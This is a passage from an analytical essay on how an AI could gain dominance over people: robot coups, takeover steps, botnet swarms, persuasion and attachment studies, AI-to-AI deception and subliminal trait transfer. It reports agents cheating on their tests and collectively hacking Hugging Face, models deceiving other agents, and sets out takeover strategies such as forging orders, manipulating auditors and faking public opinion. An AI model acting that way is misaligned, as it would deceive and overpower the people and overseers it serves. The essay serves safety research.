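Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, provided they could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes more believable and may soon come true. Hume made a similar point in his remark about the presumed opinion of others.

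Suppose an officer must either go along with a coup or resist it, and that ending up on the losing side costs 10. The officer prefers the old government, which makes resisting worth an extra 2. If q is the chance that the coup succeeds, the two choices are worth:

- Go along: −10 × (1 − q)
- Resist: −10 × q + 2

Going along is better whenever q is above 60%. An army can therefore hand over power even if every officer prefers the old government, provided each expects the others to go along.

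Military robots could make a coup easier. Davidson thinks a plotter might need only 10% of them to be loyal if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The inaction of the 90% would let the coup succeed, even though doing nothing sounds like the cautious setting for a military robot.

An AI that openly declared itself ruler would have more trouble with human officers. If they dreaded rule by a machine so much that resisting was worth 12 instead of 2, going along would never be the better choice, even if the coup were certain to succeed. Each officer could also safely guess that the others felt the same. An AI would do better to forge orders from a general or to work through a human leader.

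### When the AI acts for itself

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on human plotters. An AI with its own goals would find some of the plotters' steps easier and others much harder. The comparison below is an inference from Davidson and colleagues' argument.

| Step | Human leader | AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Getting forces that obey | Needs developers or officials to make the AI loyal | Could use copies of itself, if they share its goals |
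| Getting advanced capabilities | Has access as head of an AI company, or must demand it | Has its own abilities but does not own the computers it runs on |
| Putting robots into the army | Can order it openly and claim legal authority | Has to persuade or deceive someone with authority |
| Hacking existing robots | Needs an AI with the skill | Needs the same skill |
| Building a secret force | Can use the factories of a company or state | Must get factories, or misuse ones it already manages |
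| Winning acceptance afterwards | Can claim an office that people recognise | Has no such office |

A human leader's main difficulty is knowing whether the AI is loyal. An AI acting for itself would not have this problem with its own loyalty, though it might with other systems. It would mainly be held back by its lack of authority. A president can openly put robots into the army and defend the decision in court. An AI that tried to do this for itself would be breaking the law from the start, and its developer could shut it down or retrain it.

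An AI could get around this by letting a human seize power first. Davidson describes a president who gives an AI control of a robot army, wrongly believing that it is loyal to him. His coup succeeds, which brings the AI much closer to taking over. The coup combines the president's authority, which the AI lacks, with AI-controlled soldiers that will not refuse orders. The argument about human coups therefore matters even to someone who worries only about AI takeover.

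### How much AI still needs people

Hume's first two steps fail only if machines can do without people, and in late 2026 they cannot. AI can write software and order goods, but people still do most of the physical work that keeps it running: they build data centres, replace broken parts, operate power grids and deliver fuel. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it relies on equipment that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. An AI that seized a data centre would still not control the factories that could replace its chips.

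Robots are good at repetitive jobs in factories and warehouses, but none can take over the varied work of an electrician. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. They cited a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Similarly, some drones can find and hit a target without a pilot, but people still make, arm, launch and repair them.

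Dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because an AI might need human labour for only a limited time. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and it could get no replacements, it would still have about 59% of them after five years. Five years might be long enough to build robots and a crude supply chain. However, the AI could last only until the first essential resource ran out, and it would have far less time to secure electricity, because a grid can fail within hours if nobody manages it.

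Being needed doesn't always give people power. Each technician in a power station could refuse to work for an AI, but one refusal achieves little if the AI can hire or threaten someone else. The technicians would have to refuse together, and each would want to know that the others would join. A regime can prevent them from organising by watching their messages and punishing the first few who speak up. An AI attempting a sudden takeover in 2026 would need thousands of specialists in several countries, and this dependence on human labour protects people. It would give less protection against an AI that already controlled the police.

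### Amodei's warning about the internet

Without robots, an AI could do more to seize communications than other resources, since it can attack computers remotely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

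Amodei thought that a swarm with similarly bad goals and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He did not predict that a swarm would do this. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it could grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

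Sabin (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that several security specialists found it implausible that AI agents could take over the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify pointed out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei had given few specifics. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off their safety classifiers, so the incident is limited evidence about ordinary use.

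Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called AI agents' dependence on resources "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs little to run once an attacker has hijacked the devices, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. If they use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computers.

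The need for computing power limits a swarm of AI agents, but that limit might not hold. A hijacked security camera cannot run a leading AI model, so the swarm would have to do its planning on a much smaller number of powerful machines, and defenders could concentrate on those. But a swarm that was good at hacking might steal time on such machines instead of paying for it. It also would not need to control every network. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Axios that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers.

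Even a successful botnet would leave an AI well short of dominance. The AI could threaten to cut off hospitals and banks, and some governments might give in. But it would need many of the same networks and power stations, and people could disconnect machines and rebuild them, though this would cause severe disruption. Amodei's scenario is best understood as a warning that an AI could do enormous damage long before it could hold on to what it had seized.

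### Rival systems

Other AI systems might stop one that tried to seize power. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of this objection when he asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop someone from doing harm with it. Davidson answered that the plotter might have much better AI than anyone else. A president would also control the hardware. Opponents could ask their own AI for advice, but they could not install it in the army's robots or give it the legal powers of a government office.

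The objection is stronger against an AI acting for itself. Governments and companies would own most of the robots and computers, and could use other AI systems to defend this hardware. Davidson also expects a future military to have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors would review the designs, and officers would already be looking for Chinese sabotage. He thinks it may be too hard for one AI to make sure it could control all of this equipment.

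That protection depends on the systems being truly different. If one developer's AI were much better than the rest, the army's suppliers might all use it to design their products. A rushed programme might also reuse software across many weapons, so that a few flaws would let an attacker into most of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that armies buy from several suppliers, and that those suppliers use AI from several developers. If the suppliers all used the same developer's AI, the army could still have a single point of failure.

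### Trade, conquest and retaliation

An AI strong enough to win a war might still prefer to trade because, as Adam Bales points out, trade could get it the same labour at less risk. To illustrate, suppose the disputed resources are worth 100 and peaceful trade would give the AI 30. A war would destroy 40, leaving the AI with 60 if it won and nothing if it lost. War would then gain the AI more on average than trade only if its chance of winning were above 50%.

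An AI that fears being switched off has more reason to choose war. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that people will shut it down before it gets anything from peace, trade is worth only 18 to it, and a 30% chance of victory is enough to make war worthwhile. People could bring that threshold back to 50% by removing the risk of shutdown, or by keeping the risk and raising the AI's share from 30 to 50. Removing the risk takes fewer resources, but it gives up the power that stops the AI from becoming dominant.

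Trade also becomes less attractive to an AI as robots improve. While a robot costs $18 an hour, hiring a person may often be cheaper. If that cost fell below $1, few people could live on a wage that matched it. Trade might still bring gains, because even someone who is worse at everything can be worth hiring for the jobs where the gap is smallest. But those gains might not cover the food, land and energy a person needs, in which case an AI with no concern for people might value the land more than the workers.

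Nuclear weapons could make conquest dangerous for an AI even if people had lost every other military advantage. The AI would depend on data centres and power stations, which are easy targets because they are large and hard to move. Missile submarines are hard to find and have human crews, so an AI could not count on disabling them all by hacking. An AI that cared about its long-term future would have to take the threat seriously.

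But the threat has limits. Launching the missiles would kill huge numbers of the people they were meant to protect, so an AI might doubt that anyone would do it. The AI might also have copies in places nobody knew about. If it cared only about finishing some task next week, it might not care what happened afterwards. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a country with superintelligent AI could develop weapons that change the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and a rogue AI might do the same.

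Nuclear deterrence also needs an event to respond to, and it works best against an open attack by a known enemy. An AI that gained control of factories and ministries through a long series of purchases and software contracts might never do anything to provoke a nuclear strike.

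## Control through what people want

Missiles, strikes and off switches protect people only if someone wants to use them. An AI could get around all these defences by changing what people want. It might argue with them, make them fond of it, choose what they see, change what they believe others think, or advise them every day until they want whatever it recommends.

Many experiments on AI persuasion do not show whether people's wants have changed. In a typical one, people rate how far they agree with a policy, such as building more nuclear power stations, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot and answer again. Someone whose score goes up may now believe that nuclear power is safer than they had thought, or may have come to care more about the climate. Only the change in values, like the attachment in the council example, is control of motives. The change in belief is deception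 if the chatbot misled them, and learning otherwise.

### Argument and information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared four things that might make a model more persuasive:

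- **Training.** They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. With this method, a small model that anyone can download shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, which put it level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.
- **Instructions.** Models that they told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points. Models that they simply told to be as persuasive as possible managed 8.3.
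- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- **Personal information.** Giving the model details about the person added only 0.4 points.

An AI, including one controlled by a small group, could therefore become much more persuasive without becoming much larger. The finding about personal information is less settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. If the smaller estimate is right, an AI would gain little from collecting personal information about each voter.

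Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 got 62% of its claims right when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, and 78% when they did not. Lying does not seem to have caused the added persuasion, since a model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

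Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI systems with skilled people. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and they registered their plans in advance. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy, with these results in points on the 0–100 scale:

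| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
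| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The best persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, so lack of effort probably does not explain the gap.

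Speed probably explains the AI's advantage in persuasion. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. An AI might therefore have a much smaller advantage in a spoken meeting, where it could not go faster than its listeners could follow.

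Both sets of experiments measured agreement with policies, so neither separated changes in beliefs from changes in wants. But if the number of factual claims matters so much, the AI was probably changing what people believed about a policy more than what they cared about.

Most of the effect also wore off. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of it remained after one month. In September 2026 they resurveyed people from the comparison with experts, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, whereas only about 1% would have remained after five months if it had kept shrinking by about 60% a month. A small part of the change may therefore last much longer than the rest. This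 estimate is rough, because the AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points and the two studies used different models.

### From opinions to actions

An AI that wanted to stay in charge would need people to act for it, or at least not against it. The last of the 2026 experiments therefore measured donations. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Talking to a canvasser increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with chatting about something else, and talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

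The AI may have persuaded people who already cared about children that their money would help, without making anyone care more. Hackenburg and colleagues had told it to explain what donations achieve. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

A separate pair of experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different skills. AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions most but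 was the least effective way to get people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act won more signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI got these supporters to act on something they already wanted. That falls short of controlling their motives, but an AI that some people already liked could still organise them to defend it without converting anyone else.

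### Emotional attachment

People can also come to want an AI's company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured what people wanted more directly than the persuasion experiments did. They adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

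The researchers distinguished liking, which is how much people enjoy something, from wanting, which is how much they seek it out. People usually want what they like, but a gambler may keep playing after he stops enjoying the game. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and scored about 6 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

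This is modest evidence that the chatbot's manner, rather than any argument, changed what people wanted. Sadness rose mainly in the last week of the month, when people were about to lose daily access, and some sadness at a parting is normal. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions. The warm versions led to about one additional such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters.

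Other studies describe how attachment grows. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), users find that a chatbot does not judge them and usually responds with approval, so they tell it more. This strengthens both the relationship and their reliance on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found the same sequence in users' conversations, where people expressed dependency after describing their problems and receiving support. One user told a companion called Alaric, "You mean so much to me". Another was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Users accustomed to a certain kind of affection could be hurt when the AI's behaviour changed. An AI could also control their actions by threatening such a change.

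Other evidence suggests that companions are less gripping than this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting to an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted lower well-being because users had less contact with other people, but this does not show which came first. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot neither improved nor damaged people's emotional and social health.

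This can happen without anyone planning it. Developers often train models on what users prefer in short exchanges, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones. In the experiment, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, because they found the warmest one off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unadjusted chatbot to that moderate level of warmth.

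Users of the warm versions also saw the AI more as a friend and less as a tool, by about 14 points. They became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, though most still thought they were not. This shift matters for dominance because people who regard an AI as a conscious friend may think it wrong to switch it off, which would make them like the attached councillors.

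### What people see

An AI that answers people's questions or ranks their news could influence them without arguing for anything. The newsletter essay *Believe Me* urges journalists to worry about the systems that determine what people see as much as about what information is available. A reader who never sees a report about an AI's failures has no reason to want that AI replaced. At first this affects only people's beliefs, but over years it could also change what they want.

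No experiment on AI has lasted long enough to test this, but governments have tried something similar in schools. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied a new politics curriculum that the Chinese government introduced between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping students' views. Provinces changed over in different years, and a student who started high school one year could have entirely different textbooks from a student who had started the year before. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the textbooks from other changes:

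effect = (change between year groups where the textbooks changed) − (change between the same year groups where they did not)

Suppose trust in officials rose by 6 points between two year groups in a province that changed its textbooks, and by 2 points in a province that did not. The textbooks would then account for the 4-point difference. The researchers applied a more elaborate version of this method to a survey of nearly 2,000 students at Peking University.

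The new textbooks often worked. Students who had used them trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. These views moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, which, if views followed a bell curve, would move a student from the middle of the old group ahead of about 54–58% of that group. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the textbooks had not simply made students more trusting overall.

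The government had less success changing the attitudes closest to wants. Students did not develop a significantly stronger national identity. Their support for protecting the environment fell slightly instead of rising, perhaps because the government was also promoting economic growth. They were less likely to invest in stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not change significantly. Cantoni and colleagues point out that these students had few chances to take part in politics.

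The study is still more worrying than the chatbot experiments in one respect, because three years of lessons seem to have had a more lasting effect than fifteen minutes of argument. The students had left high school by the time they took the survey, and the effects were similar for older and younger students who had used the new textbooks. The textbooks had these effects even though students knew that the government had political reasons for what it taught and could read other views online. An AI tutor would also have years of a child's attention, and unlike a textbook it could detect when a lesson had failed and try another. We don't know whether that would be enough to change a child's deeper values.

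### What other people seem to think

David Hume thought that a tyrant's power depended partly on what each subject believed about the others' opinions. An AI could exploit this by making an opinion look more common than it is, for instance by running thousands of social media accounts or exaggerating public support in its answers.

Suppose a resident wants her town to replace its AI system, and saying so in public is worth 3 to her. Disagreeing with her neighbours reduces that value by 4 times the share of them she thinks disagree with her. If she thinks half of them disagree, speaking out is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she does. If fake accounts convince her that 90% disagree, speaking out is worth 3 − 3.6 = −0.6, so she keeps quiet. Her neighbours then hear one fewer critic, which makes the false impression a little more convincing to them.

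So far the AI has only deceived her; she still wants to replace the system. It would change people's motives if they came to share the opinion they thought everyone else held. This might be most likely among children and newcomers, who would have no earlier opinion of their own and see no public disagreement.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works for an AI. As the psychologist Tom Stafford explains in *Language models are persuasive* (2025), one instruction in the 2025 experiments told the model to show people that others agreed with its position. This was less effective than telling the model to use facts. But a chatbot saying that most people agree is a weak substitute for a crowd, and the experiment did not test what happens when everyone around a person appears to agree.

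### Daily advice

An AI adviser could change what people want without trying to persuade them of anything in particular. Someone might first ask it which film to watch and like its suggestions. Later they ask about jobs and friendships, and begin to ask before thinking about the question themselves. The adviser now puts their vaguer preferences into words. After some years they have tried mostly what it recommended and have learned to enjoy much of it. They might sincerely say that the adviser knows what they want, although it helped create those wants.

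This account is partly speculation, because researchers have not followed people for years while varying the advice they receive. The closest evidence, from Kirk and colleagues, covers four weeks. They measured reliance by asking whether people acted on the chatbot's advice, used its information and wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who talked about personal matters relied on it more than those who talked about politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) also discusses people who become dependent through routine use of AI. It cites a 2026 paper in Science, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which found that chatbots that flatter their users pose a similar danger.

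Daily advice would be a slow and unreliable way for an AI to win a particular vote. But it would suit an AI that could wait, because the AI would not have to make false claims and its users would keep coming back voluntarily.

### Could influence lead to dominance?

A 13-point shift in a paid experiment falls far short of control of a country. Participants had agreed to take part, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. In a later commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Stafford doubts that most people give opposing views that much sincere attention in daily life. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the conditions in which AI was most persuasive would be hard to reproduce outside a survey.

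Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to remove an AI system, with 55% for removal and 45% against. To tie the vote, the AI must win over about one in 11 of its opponents. In the comparison with experts, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, the AI would need to have a full conversation with about a fifth of its opponents shortly before the vote. This would be difficult for a campaign that has to interrupt strangers, but easier for an AI that people already talked to every day. A third of the adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

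Repeated conversations might also have a larger effect than one. If ten conversations each left a lasting change of 1.9 points, and the changes added up, the total would be 19 points. But they might not add up, because someone who hears the same argument ten times learns little after the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The persuasion experiments paired people with strangers. An AI that had supported someone through a divorce might change their mind about politics more easily, just as a friend would.

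Stafford gives three reasons why persuasive AI should not cause special alarm. People who hear one side are likely to hear the other too. If models spread falsehoods, people will learn to distrust them. And since the models persuade mainly with evidence, they must use the same facts as everyone else, which favors whoever has the better case.

Rival persuaders would protect people only if they were about equally good and disagreed with one another. Human campaigners would start at a disadvantage against an AI, so its opponents would need AI systems of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying those systems could then decide which positions the systems argue for. An AI could also stay in power without winning every debate. If most people's AI advisers ran on the same model, they might disagree about taxes and still all recommend keeping that model.

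Facts limit what an AI can persuade people to believe, but only loosely. The 2025 experiments used a balanced set of issues, with many positions from both left and right, and the models generally moved people towards whichever position the researchers had assigned. Evidently, most political questions have enough facts to make a case for either side. Stafford's argument is strongest where the facts clearly favour one side. For instance, an AI that had just caused a fatal blackout would find it hard to persuade the victims' families that it was safe.

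His argument also concerns beliefs more than wants. A user can become attached to a companion without being told anything false, and may miss it even if they know exactly how it works. They might also stop believing its claims about politics and still want to talk to it every evening. This is the main reason to treat attachment as a separate danger from persuasion, even though the evidence for large effects is weaker for attachment.

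An AI might need to influence only a few people. Suppose a committee of nine decides whether to keep an AI system, and five members want to remove it. The AI needs to change one of those five minds. Even if each member had only a 10% chance of giving way, and their decisions were independent, it would succeed about 41% of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Officials may be harder to persuade than survey volunteers because they know the subject and have more at stake. In the comparison with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue. Officials also have colleagues who can challenge what the AI tells them. But officials use the AI for work, so it would not have to compete for their attention, and it could keep trying to persuade the same person for months. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems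 as possible targets.

A committee could remove much of an AI's speed advantage by limiting it to short written statements and giving members days to check each claim, since an AI restricted to human speed and length did no better than a good debater. These limits would not reduce the AI's influence over a member who had talked to it every night for three years and did not want to lose it.

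## Absorbing other agents

An agent that an AI has absorbed can no longer resist it, because the agent no longer exists as a separate decision-maker. By contrast, a committee member who has grown attached to an AI might still fall out with it, and a minister who has given in to a threat might later refuse. Destroying a rival without replacing it also ends its resistance, but this isn't absorption, because nobody takes over the rival's decisions.

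Absorption is much easier with AI systems than with people. Someone who kills a business rival can seize the rival's land and machines, but not the rival's ability to use them. In *Paths to singleton*, an essay from about 2016, Benjamin Hoffman points out that this limit might matter less among AI systems. An AI that seized another's computers could run copies of itself on them, and the copies might use them as well as the previous owner did. Developers can also retrain an AI system to pursue different goals, which nobody can reliably do to a person.

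Most of the evidence so far concerns something milder, in which AI systems influence one another and remain separate.

### Influence between AI systems

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one AI agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. Their "coercion" is control of actions, because it threatens or imposes penalties. Their "persuasion" covers changes in beliefs as well as preferences, so it does not isolate control of motives. In the three of their five settings where one agent had to approve or reject the other's proposal, deception raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points, persuasion by 19 and coercion by 6.

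In the other two settings, the agents were equals. One was a negotiation in which two AI assistants, each working for a different user, had to agree on a time for a meeting. An assistant that negotiated fairly got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. The other instructions had these results:

| Instruction | Got its preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
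| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Smith and colleagues scored each negotiation 1 for the preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Deception raised the average score by 0.29. Persuasion and coercion achieved little overall, because so many of the talks collapsed. Under persuasion, this usually happened when the target, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the other assistant held out for more. (The coercion runs had a lower limit on the number of turns, which may have increased the share without a deal.)

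In the other setting, two AI agents researched how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, sharing a forum, a leaderboard and a set of files. One had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. Smith et al. tested only persuasion here. It raised the share of targeted agents that changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 when one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried it on another. Sonnet was also effective against other models, so this result doesn't show that copies are especially easy to persuade. Several attackers, including GPT-5.4, had little or no effect.

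The agents were instructed to influence each other, so these results measure their ability to do so, not their inclination. They also show that a second decision-maker can block an outcome, since an assistant that refuses a bad meeting time can leave both sides with nothing. An AI that wanted to be sure of getting its way would therefore have a reason to remove the assistant instead of arguing with it.

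### How 700 agents joined one attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came to work together, although nobody had told them to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI to read the agents' messages and reasoning.

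OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and each was supposed to work alone. Some had tasks they could not complete as intended and began looking for ways to cheat. In doing so, they discovered they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The attack began as a side project of a few agents. On July 11, after one of them had found a way in and another had posted instructions, participation on the board climbed quickly from about 20% to over 90%. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Most had several motives:

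- 97 wanted access to the program that they thought would grade them, or information about it.
- 89 were looking for solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 had a broader interest in getting hold of shared infrastructure or passwords.
- 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the overall pattern is clear. Most of the agents joined because they thought the attack might help them pass their own tests. Coordinators assigned jobs to the other agents but had not taken control of them. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

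A few agents came closer to giving up their independence. Some of the group's experiments required a volunteer to risk failing its own task so that others could learn something. One agent promised to volunteer, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. The first agent was still weighing the request, so it remained a separate decision-maker, though it gave the group's interests a lot of weight.

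The agents were also closely related. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Agents with the same training may form coalitions easily because they already reason alike. If so, an AI that could make many copies of itself would have less need to win over unrelated agents.

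### Traits that pass through training data

An AI might also change another system by producing its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

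In those experiments, the preference passed from teacher to student only if both had started as the same base model. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the models' identical initial settings. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its settings in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved, so the student also acquires the love of owls. Most of the numbers seem to matter little. According to work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends mainly on rare places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

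Dubiński and colleagues showed that more than simple tastes can spread in this way:

- **A skill.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, against 95.2% for the teacher.
- **A hidden rule.** A teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its numbers did so 23.5% of the time, and never for men's names.
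- **A tendency to cheat.** The researchers altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at a chess task. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Other researchers find the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) produced it with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, but it disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions before a question. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

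Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they trained a whole model, so LoRA is not essential, though their models were very small. They also found that preferences can pass between different models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the chosen animal more strongly than every student in the comparison group did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with a typical gain of less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from one model, OLMo, to another, Qwen.

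An AI might be able to pass on its preferences even without writing the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model only on its own answers and the scores a judge model gave them, and the student still picked up the judge's preference. They did not detect this effect when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

Companies already use AI systems to write training data and to grade other models, so an AI in either job could pass on some of its traits without leaving any visible sign in the data. This would be a partial form of rewriting. But the students in these experiments acquired weaker versions of their teachers' traits, and a liking for owls is much narrower than a goal that guides everything a system does. The method also works best between closely related models, so it would help an AI shape its own successors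 much more than it would help it absorb an unrelated rival.

### Replacement by copies

Hoffman describes a simple model of how AI systems might absorb one another by force. Many agents each control a small share of the world's resources. Each can spend effort on improving itself, trading, attacking others or defending itself, and an agent that conquers another gets everything the other had. A stronger agent attacks when it expects to gain more from conquest than from spending the same effort elsewhere.

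His condition for an attack can be written as a formula:

p × s × R > C

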